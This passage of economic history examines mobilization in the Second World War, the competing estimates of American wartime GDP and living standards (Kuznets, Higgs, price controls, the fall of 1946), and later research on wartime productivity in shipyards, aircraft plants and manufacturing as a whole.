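| Italy | $3,244 | 11 | 15 (1939–41) | 23% |
| Japan | $2,356 | 6 | 43 (1942–44) | 76% |
| Soviet Union | $2,150 | 33 | 44 (1940–42) | 61% |

The Soviet Union made the largest shift, but its lead depends on the measure. Its rise of 44 percentage points is at prewar prices, and the rise at current prices was much smaller. Nearly half of the 44 points also came from the fall in Soviet GNP, which raised the war effort's share without moving any resources into it.

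Japan's military burden was already 22 per cent in 1939, when the country was fighting in China, and rose by only 11 points in the next three years. It rose by another 43 points between 1942 and 1944, when Japan was losing the war. Nobody knows how wartime prices distorted the Japanese and Italian figures, because the data to correct them do not exist.

### Why compulsion was not enough in Italy and Japan

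Italy entered the war in June 1940. Its defence burden reached 23 per cent in 1941, about the share that Germany and Japan had reached in 1939, and then declined slightly. GDP barely changed, and output of combat aircraft fell from 3,500 in 1941 to 2,800 in 1942. Harrison attributes the failure partly to Italian firms' reliance on craft methods, but more to the loss of imports. Italy depended on foreign fuel and materials, and the Allied navies limited the European Axis powers to overland trade. Neither the government's strong efforts to control the economy nor the arrival of fighting in Italy in 1943 raised the defence burden.

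Japan's government gained more control and achieved much more. Output of combat aircraft rose from 6,300 in 1942 to 21,000 in 1944, nearly as many as Britain made that year, and output of major naval vessels rose from 68 to 248. Japanese industry also gained a great deal from adopting mass production. GDP fell by 4 per cent over the same two years, so all of this growth came from diverting resources from other uses or from better methods. Tank production was among the uses cut, falling from 1,200 to 400.

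The surge could not last, because Japan also depended on imports, which the Allied blockade was cutting off. Officials could order textile workers into aircraft factories, but that did not supply the oil and ore Japan needed. Japanese GDP fell by 24 per cent in 1945.

The Soviet government used compulsion at least as harshly as Japan's did and kept its economy going. Unlike Japan, it had a territory that supplied most of its own food, fuel and ores, and it received American aid when its own output ran short. It could also take food from the countryside by force. Compulsion can therefore speed up a transfer of resources, but only if the country has the resources or can import them.

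### Explanations of the ceiling

Historians long explained the different levels of mobilization by how near each country was to the fighting and how closely its government planned the economy. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States ranked in that order on both counts, and in how much of their economies they mobilized. Historians thought that danger at home made people willing to accept sacrifices, and that planning turned this willingness into weapons. In his 1988 article Harrison himself stressed central coordination, contrasting Soviet and British controls with Germany's rival agencies, which he thought had left much of the German economy unmobilized.

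Ten years later he rejected both explanations as general rules. Mobilization in Italy and Japan stayed low through 1943, even as the war came closer. Japan had strict central control but mobilized late. The Soviet Union made its greatest shift in 1942, when its administration was in chaos. Newer research had also found that Germany moved much of its civilian economy into the war early, and that the slack was inside its military industry, which used resources wastefully.

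In Harrison's later account, a country's prewar income per head and its access to trade set the limit. A rich country has more income above subsistence, and better transport and administration to move it. Britain's economy held together despite its small size and need for imports because it was rich and could still trade by sea.

Poverty affects a war economy mainly through farming. When a poor country goes to war, its small industrial sector switches to weapons and stops making the cloth and tools that farmers buy. Farmers then have little reason to sell their crops, so they eat more of them or feed them to their animals. The army gets priority for the food that does reach the market, and town workers go short. If the government holds food prices down, farmers sell even less. Germany had the same problem with farmers in the countries it occupied, and obtained more food from industrial France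 than from agricultural Ukraine.

Harrison tested the claim in 2004 on fourteen cases from the two world wars, using the rise in the military or government share of GDP in the first full year of fighting. In his equation, doubling a country's income per head increases the rise by about 19 percentage points, and being separated from the fighting by an ocean reduces it by about 18. The equation accounts for more than four-fifths of the variation between countries. The table above fits this fairly well. Leaving out the Soviet Union, the two richest countries made the largest first-year shifts, and the rest rank exactly by income.

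This evidence is weaker than it looks. The equation includes a separate term for the Soviet command economy, worth about 32 points, which applies to only one case, so the equation fits the Soviet case exactly, whatever the true reason for the Soviet performance. Without that term, the equation explains 43 per cent of the variation, and income has no statistically significant effect. Harrison ran a similar test on wartime GDP growth in twenty cases. Income also lost its effect in that test when he allowed for distance, because the distant countries were also the rich ones.

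Income also predicts the peak burden poorly. Japan, one of the two poorest countries in the table, reached the highest share, and the United States, the richest, had the second-lowest peak, after Italy. Harrison's argument better explains how fast a country can shift resources and how long it can sustain the effort. By that standard, Japan's 76 per cent is a sign of weakness, since its economy collapsed within a year.

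Harrison found a firmer relationship between a country's wealth and the share of its people who served as soldiers. Across seventeen countries in the Second World War, richer ones enlisted a larger share of their people, and the Soviet Union fit this pattern. It could equip an army as well as much richer countries could, but it could not spare the workers to enlist an unusual share of its population. Harrison had already observed in 1989 that the Soviet commitment of labour to the war, though very heavy, was less impressive by international standards than its commitment of output.

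### The release of war plants in 1945

Governments began cutting production before the fighting ended. British factories made about 1,890 combat aircraft a month in 1944 and 1,240 a month between January and August 1945, a fall of about a third. The American monthly rate fell by about a quarter and the Soviet rate by a seventh. Ford finished its last Liberator at Willow Run in June 1945, while the United States was still at war with Japan.

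Spending fell more slowly than aircraft output. By Harrison's 1988 measure, which counts only what each country financed itself, the American defence burden fell from 54 per cent of national income in 1944 to 44 per cent in 1945, and the British burden from 47 to 36 per cent. The 1945 figures are averages for a year that was mostly wartime, and both countries' armed forces were slightly larger on average that year than in 1944. GDP fell in 1945 by 4 per cent in Britain and by 2 per cent in the United States, where a much larger fall followed in 1946.

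According to Harrison, employment in the Soviet Union's specialized defence plants fell from 2.9 million in 1944 to 2.1 million in 1945. Their output fell by 30 per cent but was still three and a half times the 1940 level. Civilian industry gained 2.2 million workers, far more than the defence plants released, but its output rose by only 8 per cent. Many of its factories were in territory the German army had devastated, and converted plants needed new tools and supplies before they could make civilian goods again.

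## The dispute since 1945 over American wartime GDP and living standards

American real GDP rose by 59 per cent between 1940 and 1944 in Harrison's series. The US Department of Commerce, which compiles the official figures, has published growth rates ranging from 59 to more than 80 per cent for the same four years. Simon Kuznets, who had argued in 1942 for a smaller war programme, later estimated about 25 per cent. The economic historian Robert Higgs left out all military spending and found a fall of 3 per cent. These estimates use much the same spending records, but they differ in how they price weapons and soldiers and in whether they count either at all.

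### How the base year changes the official figures

The Commerce Department produced its first estimate of gross national product (GNP) in January 1942. According to the College of Coastal Georgia's *How GDP Came to Be, Part Three*, the estimate suggested that the country could meet a proposed defence budget of $56 billion for 1943, but only by cutting production of consumer durables by 70 per cent, business investment by 80 per cent and basic consumer goods by 4 per cent.

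Older definitions of national income would have shown the economy shrinking as factories switched to weapons. *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets*, on the blog Bet On It, reports that in 1941 a federal agency failed to win approval for higher government spending on these grounds. GNP included everything the government bought, so it could show total production rising while civilians received less.

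Higgs (1992), in *Wartime Prosperity?*, compares two official estimates of American GNP. GNP grew by 59 per cent between 1940 and 1944 in the version published in 1975, which uses 1958 prices, and by 79 per cent in the 1990 version, which uses 1982 prices. Higgs (1999), in *From Central Planning to the Market*, cites a later version at 1987 prices, in which growth was about 20 per cent a year from 1941 to 1943 and 8.4 per cent in 1944, or more than 80 per cent in total. Harrison's figures are in 1990 dollars, but their year-to-year growth matches the 1975 version, so they are not based on 1990 prices for American weapons.

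Each new base year raised estimated wartime growth because military goods had become more expensive relative to everything else since 1945, so later prices gave wartime weapons more weight. The opposite happened in the Soviet case, where weapons became cheaper and later prices gave their growth less weight.

Since 1996 government statisticians have used a chained index, which measures growth between neighbouring years at the prices of those two years and links the results. Much later prices therefore have less effect on the wartime figures. Between 1945 and 1947 GDP fell by 22 per cent at 1987 prices, but by only 12 per cent, from $2,012 billion to $1,776 billion, in the chained figures that the economics website Econlib (2010) quotes.

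### What counts as output in a war

Kuznets set out the main ways of treating war output in national product while the war was still going on. In peacetime, he reasoned, an economy produces for consumers, so net national product includes all consumer goods but only additions to the stock of buildings and machines, because a machine that replaces a worn-out one does not raise future consumption. A bomber does not fit easily into either group. In *Treatment of War Output*, Kuznets (1945) calculated national product under different views of what the economy was for.

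If the economy's only purpose is still to serve consumers, weapons are a kind of capital that protects future consumption, and only net additions to the stock count towards national product. Kuznets assumed a 30-year cycle from one major war to the next, beginning in 1939, with total war output of $349 billion at 1939 prices. He deducted an equal share of this, $11.6 billion, each year as used up. The United States made only $1.4 billion of war goods in 1939, so net war output that year was minus $10.2 billion. In 1943 it was plus $38.6 billion. Over the full 30 years the additions and deductions cancel out, so war production adds nothing to national product. Kuznets also tried a version in which soldiers' services and ammunition are used up within a year, while ships, guns and war plants last for ten years or more.

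If winning the war is the country's only purpose, consumer goods count only where they help enlarge the workforce or make it more productive. If supplying consumers is an equal purpose, consumer goods and war goods both count in full.

| Net national product, billion dollars, current prices | 1939 | 1943 | 1943 as a multiple of 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons as capital, used up evenly over 30 years | 60.6 | 150.1 | 2.5 |
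| Weapons as capital, used up according to type | 71.7 | 133.3 | 1.9 |
| War as the only purpose | 14.4 | 83.7 | 5.8 |
| Consumers and war as equal purposes | 72.2 | 167.1 | 2.3 |

The multiples include inflation because they are based on current prices. Kuznets thought the war-only view was never really valid, since even a tightly controlled economy has to provide for everyday life. For the short period of a major war, he accepted treating war and everyday life as equal purposes. This view is the closest to the official accounts.

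### Pricing weapons that no market sells

Many of the weapons of 1943 had not existed in 1939, and the government was the only buyer, so Kuznets (1945) had no prewar market prices for them. In *National Product, 1939-1943*, he tried to estimate the price each would have had in 1939 if munitions factories had been as efficient as established peacetime industries.

He first estimated the cost of hiring the labour and capital that went into weapons, using wages, profits and taxes in five industries that did much of the war work. He then needed to know how much those resources produced. He had little evidence on this, so he tried three assumptions for the first half of 1943. In all three, efficiency in munitions had risen by two-thirds since 1939, but to different levels.

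| Efficiency of munitions production in early 1943 (the five industries in 1939 = 100) | Growth of real gross national product, 1939 to 1943 |
|---|---|
| 80 | 49% |
| 105 | 62% |
| 130 | 73% |
| No adjustment for the level of efficiency | 85% |

The growth rates come from dividing Kuznets's product at current prices by his price indexes. The government received war output worth $81 billion in 1943 at that year's prices. At an efficiency of 80, this comes to $45 billion at 1939 prices, because much of the money paid for wasteful and hurried production. With no adjustment, it comes to $75 billion. Kuznets preferred 80 because scattered evidence suggested that war plants used workers and materials lavishly. The official series at 1958 prices shows growth of 61 per cent for the same years, close to his middle case.

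Kuznets's figures also imply that the quantity of labour, capital and enterprise the country used, valued at 1939 prices, rose by about half between 1939 and 1943. This is a useful check because it does not depend on how efficient the munitions plants were.

Kuznets lowered his estimates after the war. His revised series, which Higgs reprints, allows for the overpricing of some weapons and excludes soldiers' pay and food. It rises by 25 per cent between 1940 and 1944. He also calculated a version, Variant III, that counts government spending only if it supplies consumers or adds to capital, including durable weapons. This version rises by only 12 per cent and is flat between 1941 and 1944.

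### Higgs's case against wartime prosperity

Higgs argued in 1992 that economists had mistaken a command economy for a prosperous one. He began with employment. Between 1940 and 1944 the number of unemployed fell by 4.6 million, or by 7.5 million if people on government relief projects count as unemployed. Over the same period the armed forces grew by 10.9 million, and most of those who served were conscripts. Higgs concluded that drafting so many men would have reduced unemployment whatever else the government did.

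He is right that a soldier under orders is not comparable to a worker who has found a job, but the draft accounts for only part of the rise in employment. Women, teenagers and retired people replaced the men who left, so the civilian labour force stayed between 54 and 56 million throughout, and a much larger share of that labour force had work. Including the armed forces, the number of people at work rose by 30 to 40 per cent between 1940 and 1944, depending on how one counts relief workers, and many of them also worked longer hours. An economy that puts so many more people to work very probably produces much more, even if much of the output is of no use to civilians.

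Higgs then removed military spending from output. Kuznets had been willing to count weapons as a final product during a "life and death struggle". Higgs replied that defence is a cost of maintaining society, and remains a cost even when a crisis makes it larger. The economists William Nordhaus and James Tobin had earlier excluded defence from their measure of economic welfare for a similar reason, calling it a regrettable necessity.

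Output excluding military spending peaked in 1941 and was 14 per cent lower in 1943. The official figures for private GDP that Higgs used in 1999 fell by the same amount over those two years. The fall is good evidence that the war took resources from civilian uses. It does not measure what the economy could produce, because both sets of figures leave out the tanks and aircraft made with those resources.

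Higgs concedes that he removes slightly too much, since some war plants and equipment were useful after 1945. How much was useful is disputed. The economic historian Alexander Field, quoted by the Independent Institute, reports that critics called the government's low sale prices for its plants a gift to the buyers, while defenders said the plants needed expensive refitting. Real private investment fell by 64 per cent between 1941 and 1943, but total investment in industry fell much less because the government paid for most new factories.

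Higgs's most radical objection is that no estimate of real output is possible for these years. He argues that tanks and loaves of bread can be added together only at prices that reflect what buyers would give up for each, and wartime officials fixed prices and decided who got what. If he is right, his own measure of civilian output is as arbitrary as the official total, because officials controlled the prices of consumer goods as well as those of weapons. He also denies that GNP can still serve as an index of production, because he thinks economics deals with choices and values, not physical output. That is a fair point about living standards, but estimating how many weapons a country can make requires an index of production, even a rough one.

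### Consumption, price control and rationing

At official prices, total real consumption rose 4 to 5 per cent from 1941 to 1944, and consumption per person hardly changed. Some writers have described this as guns and butter together. Seymour Melman, quoted by Higgs, wrote that Americans "had never had it so good."

The official price indexes are the weak point of this view. In April 1942 the federal Office of Price Administration ordered sellers to charge no more for most goods than they had in March. Sellers could evade the limit by using poorer materials, dropping discounts and services, or selling on the black market. If a shirt still costs $2 but lasts half as long, the index records no inflation. Statisticians then divide spending by a price level that is too low and overstate how much people consumed.

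The economic historians Geofrey Mills and Hugh Rockoff estimate that the official indexes understated prices by 4.9 per cent in 1944. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz put the gap at 7.7 per cent, and Kuznets's figures imply 13.4 per cent. If consumption per person was unchanged from 1941 before correcting for these gaps, the corrected figure fell by about 5 to 12 per cent. The three estimates cover all national output, not just consumer goods. Kuznets's also reflects his repricing of weapons, so the largest fall is the least reliable.

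Using Friedman and Schwartz's price index, Higgs found that consumption per person fell by 6 per cent between 1941 and 1943 and was still 2 per cent below its 1941 level in 1945. VoxEU puts consumption per person below its 1940 level throughout the war, but Higgs's table shows it equal to that level in 1942, about 2 per cent below it in 1943 and 1944, and above it in 1945.

The economic historian Harold Vatter made a different objection, that the civilian population fell by nearly five million between 1941 and 1944, so the goods went to fewer people. Consumption per civilian was roughly the same in 1944 as in 1941, using Higgs's prices and a total population of about 133 million in 1941 that grew by just over 1 per cent a year. Dividing all consumption among civilians slightly overstates how well off they were, because soldiers also spent money. Higgs was troubled by counting the draft as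 a gain for the people who stayed at home.

No price index captures everything that consumers lost. The government rationed meat, sugar, coffee, shoes, gasoline and fuel oil, and factories stopped making cars and most household appliances. Shoppers queued, searched for sellers and traded ration coupons illegally. Millions of people moved to war production centres, where housing was crowded, and landlords under rent control spent less on repairs. People also worked harder for what they consumed. Injuries per hour worked in manufacturing rose by more than 30 per cent between 1940 and 1943, and weekly hours in coal mining rose by more than half.

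The evidence therefore points to a modest fall in American civilian living standards from 1941. The fall was much smaller than in Britain, where total real consumption dropped by about a sixth. The United States met most of the war's demands through extra work and cuts in private investment and durable goods.

### Jobs and savings as gains

Even Higgs thought that civilians were probably better off during the war than in the 1930s. Anyone who wanted a job could find one, which ended a decade of insecurity. Incomes became more equal, and with rationing and price control many poor families could buy more even though the average family could not. Black workers who moved from the rural South to northern and western factories gained in particular. Average consumption figures do not reflect these gains.

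Households also saved because there was little to buy. Higgs's 1999 article says they saved about a quarter of their disposable income in 1943 and 1944, compared with 5 per cent in 1940. The usual account is that they spent these savings after the war, which prevented a slump. Higgs objects that households held more money in 1947 than in 1945, and about the same amount of government bonds. He argues that they paid for the postwar boom out of income, by cutting their saving rate to 9.5 per cent in 1946 and 4.3 per cent in 1947. But families with large bank balances can afford to save less, so his figures do not show that wartime savings were unimportant.

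It is unclear how prosperous Americans felt during the war. Higgs wrote that almost everyone thought prosperity had returned. The American Conservative's *The Myth of Wartime Prosperity* cites work by Steve Horwitz and Michael McPhillips, who found in diaries and newspapers that people at home did not think they were living through a great recovery. Diary writers are a small and unrepresentative group, but the findings are a reason to doubt later memories of the war as a boom.

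### The fall of 1946

The end of the war was a severe test of the official figures. They put the fall in GNP in 1946 at 12 per cent at 1958 prices, 19 per cent at 1982 prices and 20.6 per cent at 1987 prices. Even the smallest of these falls would be a depression in peacetime, and the largest was worse than the fall in any single year of the 1930s.

Civilian life improved in the same year. Consumption per person rose by 18 per cent in Higgs's table, and private investment was about a sixth higher than in 1941, according to Hoover Institution figures. Civilian unemployment had reached only 3.9 per cent by 1947, although the armed forces had released more than ten million people and, by the Mercatus Center's calculation, government spending had fallen from 55 per cent of GDP in 1944 to just over 16 per cent. Econlib notes that people who were young adults then tend to speak of a postwar boom.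 The GI Bill, which paid for veterans to study, does not explain the low unemployment, since Higgs calculates that the rate would have been only 1.4 points higher if all 800,000 veterans who enrolled in 1946 had been unemployed instead.

Part of the fall in GNP was real. The labour force shrank by 5.7 million between 1945 and 1947 as many wartime workers went home, and factories stopped making weapons before they had fully returned to civilian goods. The blog The Money Illusion also points to an accounting effect. Soldiers' pay counted as output but soldiers did not count as workers, so output per worker seemed to fall when they took civilian jobs.

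The end of price controls exaggerated the measured fall in real output. Officials removed the controls in stages during 1946 and 1947, and the official indexes then recorded earlier price rises that the controls had hidden. The official price index for private output rose by 22 per cent between 1945 and 1947, while the wider index of Friedman and Schwartz rose by only 9 per cent. The official indexes made real output look too high during the war, when they understated inflation, and too low in 1946, when they overstated it.

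Measured GDP fell by a fifth in 1946 while consumption, investment and civilian employment all rose, so it is a poor guide to living standards. It can still be a reasonable measure of total production, which should fall sharply when a country stops making tanks and sends its soldiers home. The 1946 figures therefore do not establish Higgs's stronger claim that the wartime rise in output was only an artefact of the accounts.

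### Evidence from counties and other countries

Comparing peacetime years avoids the problem of wartime prices. Cullen and Fishback (2006), in *Did Big Government's Largesse Help the Locals?*, compared American counties in 1939 with the same counties in the late 1940s and the 1950s. The top 20 counties received almost 40 per cent of war spending, and 43 per cent of the 3,065 counties received none, so any large and lasting effects of the spending should be visible.

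Counties that received more war spending per person gained population, because many people who moved there for war work stayed. But the spending had almost no effect on the growth of retail sales per person, on manufacturing earnings or on output per manufacturing worker. War bond sales were higher in these counties during the war, but by 1949 their residents had saved slightly less than people elsewhere. Cullen and Fishback do not claim to settle what happened to the country as a whole, and their comparison would not show a national gain that reached every county equally. But their result is evidence against the idea that war contracts made the places that won them permanently richer.

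A study by Gillian Brunet, cited by VoxEU, compared states during the war and put the multiplier at about 0.25, below Barro's national estimate of 0.6.

Canada entered the war in 1939, two years before the United States, and committed itself more heavily. Geloso and Pender (2023), in *The myth of wartime prosperity*, removed war spending from Canadian GNP and built a new price index to allow for price controls. In an article for the American Institute for Economic Research, they report that living standards fell during the war and that Canadians were about 10 per cent poorer by 1943. Their study shows that the American pattern also appears in Canadian statistics. But they define output as Higgs does, so the study cannot settle whether weapons should count as output.

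Even on ordinary measures of output, wartime growth like America's is unusual. Caplan (2002), in *How does war shock the economy?*, pooled data from many countries and found that output grew slightly faster than in peacetime when a country fought entirely on foreign soil, and far more slowly in all other wars.

The table below sets each series from Higgs's article to 100 in 1940.

| 1940 = 100 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 | 1946 |
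|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official real GNP, 1958 prices | 116 | 131 | 148 | 159 | 156 | 138 |
| Kuznets's revised estimate | 112 | 116 | 122 | 125 | 128 | 139 |
| Output without military spending | 110 | 100 | 94 | 97 | 105 | 133 |
| Consumption per person, adjusted for hidden inflation | 104 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 102 | 121 |

The three output measures differ by 62 points in 1944 but by only six in 1946, when military spending was small again. The choice of definition therefore hardly changes the estimate of American economic growth between 1940 and 1946, which is between 33 and 39 per cent on all three measures. It matters most for 1942 to 1945, the years writers usually cite as evidence of what a mobilized economy can do.

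## Research since 2001 on wartime productivity

Output per hour in American airframe plants tripled between January 1942 and March 1944, and the labour needed to build a Liberty ship fell by more than half between 1941 and 1944. Since 2001 economists have used wartime records to study how much of these gains came from experience and how much from extra equipment, and whether the gains spread to the rest of industry. Studies of particular factories and shipyards mostly find rapid improvement, while the main study of American manufacturing as a whole finds that productivity fell.

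### Learning and new equipment in the Liberty yards

In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the fall in labour hours per Liberty ship to learning by individual workers and by the yards as organizations. But the yards were also adding equipment. If a yard installs cranes while it builds its first fifty ships, the cranes reduce hours per ship as output accumulates, so an estimate of learning based only on accumulated output includes their effect.

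The economist Peter Thompson found wartime records of investment and ship quality in the National Archives. In the published version of his study (2001), he reported that the estimated rate of learning depended on whether he included the new capital figures. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) summarize his result more bluntly in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, writing that earlier studies had largely overestimated learning and that most of the rise in output per hour came from the larger capital stock.

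Some of the productivity gain also came from building lower-quality ships. In a 1997 draft about the Calship yard in Los Angeles, Thompson found that ships became more likely to develop serious fractures as output per worker rose. Poor workmanship was only one cause of the fractures, but productivity measured in hours per ship does not account for the risk of cracking.

Yards with high labour turnover might also have lost much of what they had learned. Lanier Benkard's study of Lockheed airliners found that 5 per cent of experience was lost each month, which would amount to nearly half in a year. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found much lower rates for the shipyards than earlier researchers had, and thought the true rate might well be zero.

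### Experience and the passage of time

Lafond and colleagues studied hundreds of military products. In peacetime, a product's cumulative output usually grows at a steady rate, so it is hard to tell whether its cost fell because firms had made more of it or because technology had improved. Lower prices also increase sales, so falling costs can cause output to grow as well as result from it. Wartime demand reduces both problems because the armed forces bought mainly what the fighting required, and their orders rose, levelled off and fell within a few years.

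Ford's M-20 armoured car is one of their examples. Ford began making it in May 1943, reached 400 a month that September and had cut output sharply by the spring of 1944. Labour hours per car kept falling even as output fell, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current rate of production.

The study adds a time trend to the learning curve:

unit cost = c × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

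Here c is a constant, Z is the number of units made so far, and t is time in months. The exponent b measures the effect of experience, and a is the rate at which cost would fall each month even if experience stayed the same. Lafond and colleagues estimated a and b from three data sets. The table's figures for the fall in cost with each doubling of experience are converted from their estimates of b.

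| | Labour hours per unit | Cost per unit | Contract prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 152 monthly series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 523 products, each at an early and a late date | 7 army purchasing branches, monthly |
| Average fall per month | 6.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Fall for each doubling of experience | 14% | 4% | 7% |
| Fall per month from the time trend alone | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
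| Time trend's share of the total fall | 33% | 60% | 54% |

Averaged over the three data sets, experience and the time trend each account for about half of the fall in cost. The result for labour hours is the most reliable. The contract prices cover only seven branches because the researchers left out the one that bought clothing and other ordinary goods, whose prices had risen. When they gave each remaining branch its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared.

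The time trend covers everything that lowered costs regardless of how much of a product had been made, including better machine tools and methods that spread between industries. The war probably caused some of these improvements too, since the government was paying for new factories and equipment everywhere, so the share due to experience is not the same as the share due to the war. The effect of experience varied greatly between products, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

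### Aircraft plants short of capacity

Ilzetzki's 2024 study in the *American Economic Review* uses the monthly reports that aircraft makers had to send to the Army Air Forces. The data cover 61 plants and 83 models, or 204 production lines, each making one model at one plant. The reports give the labour hours that went into the last aircraft delivered each month and the floor space in use, which he uses to measure capital. He counts aircraft of each model rather than their money value, so price changes do not affect his results.

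He first found a flaw in the usual learning-curve method. Production lines that had built more aircraft had already been more productive a year earlier. The armed forces sent orders to the plants they expected to deliver quickly, so higher productivity led to more orders, as well as more orders leading to higher productivity.

To isolate the effect of orders, Ilzetzki divided aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and trainers. Military strategy largely determined how many of each type the government wanted. In 1943, for example, the air force wanted more fighters because unescorted bombers were suffering heavy losses. He treated a rise in fighter output at all the other plants as a sign of higher military demand, and used only the part of each fighter line's growth that this national rise predicted.

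A 1 per cent rise in demand raised total factor productivity (TFP) by about a third of 1 per cent within a year. Gains were larger in plants that were already using their buildings and machines intensively when the war began. For the same rise in demand, their output per hour rose 60 per cent more than in other plants, and their TFP rose twice as much. These plants had to change how they worked because, unlike plants with spare capacity, they couldn't meet new orders by adding a shift. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity".

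He identified three changes that plants made:

- **Production methods.** Ilzetzki searched newspapers and company reports for the first mention of assembly lines and other mass-production techniques. Nearly half of the plants had adopted some by the end of the war, and almost all the adopters had used their plant intensively from the start.
- **Outsourcing.** The share of labour hours that the median plant sent to outside feeder plants rose from 10 to 30 per cent. Only the plants short of capacity sent out more work when demand rose. Many executives said after the war that subcontracting had been more trouble than it was worth, so its effect on productivity is unclear.
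- **Absenteeism.** The median plant lost about 5 per cent of its working hours to absence at the start of 1943 and 7 per cent by the end of the year. Companies paid for nurseries and buses, and one offered $10,000 in war bonds every month as prizes for perfect attendance. When demand rose, absence increased less in plants that already worked long hours.

The evidence comparing busy and less busy plants is weaker than that for the average result. Busy plants also tended to be older, and when he controlled for age in the published online appendix, his measure of military demand predicted orders only weakly. The F-statistic for this relationship was 3, and economists usually want at least 10. His evidence on production methods is a correlation, which he calls suggestive.

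Lafond and colleagues found that the current rate of output hardly mattered once they controlled for experience. Ilzetzki, by contrast, found that the effect of experience faded quickly once he controlled for current output, although he warns that the two are too closely related in his data to separate reliably.

Because he compares production lines with one another, his estimates also leave out anything that raised productivity in all plants at once, so they cannot give the total gain. He gives only rough figures for that total. The industry's TFP rose between 1942 and 1945 by about 35 per cent if output is measured by the number of aircraft, and by roughly 250 per cent if it is measured by their weight. Deciding how to count a larger and better aircraft is also the main difficulty in measuring productivity across all of manufacturing.

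### German aircraft firms before and under Speer

Albert Speer became Germany's armaments minister in February 1942. By his ministry's own index, weapons output had more than tripled by July 1944. One postwar estimate was that the workforce grew by only 30 per cent, so historians credited Speer's reforms with more than doubling output per worker.

Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005) question this account in *Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II*. They note that Speer's officials chose two months of low output as the starting point for the index, which also included weapons from occupied countries and older aircraft that factories had only repaired. The paper instead uses auditors' reports on seven firms that made up about half of the German aircraft industry.

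According to the reports, the main changes came before the war. In 1937 the aviation ministry replaced cost-plus contracts with fixed-price contracts. Under a cost-plus contract, the government repaid a firm's costs and added a percentage as profit, so higher costs meant higher profits. Under a fixed price, the firm kept at least part of any savings. In 1938 the government concentrated production on a few types and organized firms to build the Ju 88 bomber together. Junkers shared its designs and methods with the other firms, years before Speer ordered war industries to exchange know-how.

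Most of the gains in output per worker came before 1942, probably through learning by doing. After that, output grew mainly because firms had more workers and machines. In the later version of their study, *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (2010), Budrass, Scherner and Streb argue that output and productivity grew much more continuously than the index suggests.

Aircraft made up about 40 per cent of German weapons production, but Budraß and colleagues do not claim that other industries followed the same path. The aviation ministry controlled its own production until 1944, so Speer had less influence over aircraft than over tanks or ammunition. The German case also does not prove that fixed prices were necessary. Most American aircraft contracts repaid firms' costs plus a fixed fee, which gave firms little direct reason to cut costs, yet American productivity still rose quickly.

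### Falling productivity in American manufacturing as a whole

In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), the economic historian Alexander Field studied all of American manufacturing, including the factories that switched products or waited for materials. He estimates that TFP fell by 3.7 per cent a year from 1941 to 1944, by 5.1 per cent a year from 1941 to 1945, and by 1.4 per cent a year from 1941 to 1948. At those rates, TFP was about 11 per cent lower in 1944 than in 1941, and 9 per cent lower in 1948.

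Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, relies most on the comparison between 1941 and 1948, because civilian goods dominated output in both years. He points out that barely 5 per cent of American defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had taken place by December 1941.

His method subtracts the growth of labour and capital from the growth of output, weighting each by its share of income:

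TFP growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

The table uses figures from Field's 2018 paper *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, which counted only privately owned capital. The last column adds government-owned war plants, using Field's 2025 figure for capital.

| Growth, % a year | 1929–41 | 1941–48, private capital | 1941–48, with government plants |
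|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.43 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Labour | 1.22 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Capital | 1.11 | 3.90 | 6.75 |
| TFP | 3.25 | −0.55 | −1.40 |

Output per hour was almost the same in 1948 as in 1941, after growing by more than 3 per cent a year in the 1930s. TFP fell because workers had far more plant and equipment and produced no more with it. The size of the fall depends on how the government plants are counted. By Field's estimate, they added 32 per cent to private manufacturing capital in 1948. If many of them were useless for civilian goods, counting them at full value overstates the fall. Estimates of the share of wartime plant, by value, that could serve peacetime uses range from 15 per cent to three-quarters. Field argues that his figures probably understate the growth of capital, since the stock was becoming newer and contained more equipment. Even without the government plants,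 TFP falls slightly.

He gives three reasons for the decline. Manufacturers had to change products suddenly and then change back. Shortages led firms to hoard materials and left production lines waiting for parts, so expensive plant stood idle. Japanese and German attacks disrupted supplies of raw materials.

Field's figures for the war years are less certain than those for 1941 to 1948 because about 40 per cent of manufacturing output in 1944 was munitions, which had no market price. He used price indexes for consumer goods to convert the value of all output into quantities. The government's own index for military goods, developed in the late 1970s, shows munitions prices falling and would give faster growth in output, but Field doubts it. He notes that in 1943 the Commerce Department assumed munitions prices were flat because it lacked the data to measure them. The Federal Reserve's index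 of industrial production is no better for this purpose, because by 1944 more than half of it came from hours worked multiplied by assumed gains in productivity.

### How plants can improve while the sector declines

Suppose a manufacturing sector has 100 workers who make cars, and each produces 10 units of output a year at fixed prices. War breaks out and 60 of them switch to tanks. With new tools and little experience, each produces only 4 units in the first year. Output per tank worker then rises by 50 per cent a year. In the fourth year the army orders a different tank, and output per tank worker falls back to slightly above its first-year level.

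| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per car worker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Output per tank worker | – | 4 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Output per worker, whole sector | 10 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 7.0 |

In the first three years, productivity at the tank plant would more than double, while the sector as a whole would remain less productive than before the war. Ilzetzki's and Field's results can likewise both be right. Ilzetzki compares each aircraft model with itself over time, so his measure largely leaves out the losses when a factory switches models.

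As with GDP, the result also depends on the prices statisticians use. If they value each tank at twice as much, output per worker in the sector is 8.8, 11.2 and 14.8 in the first three years, and it exceeds its prewar level from the second year on.

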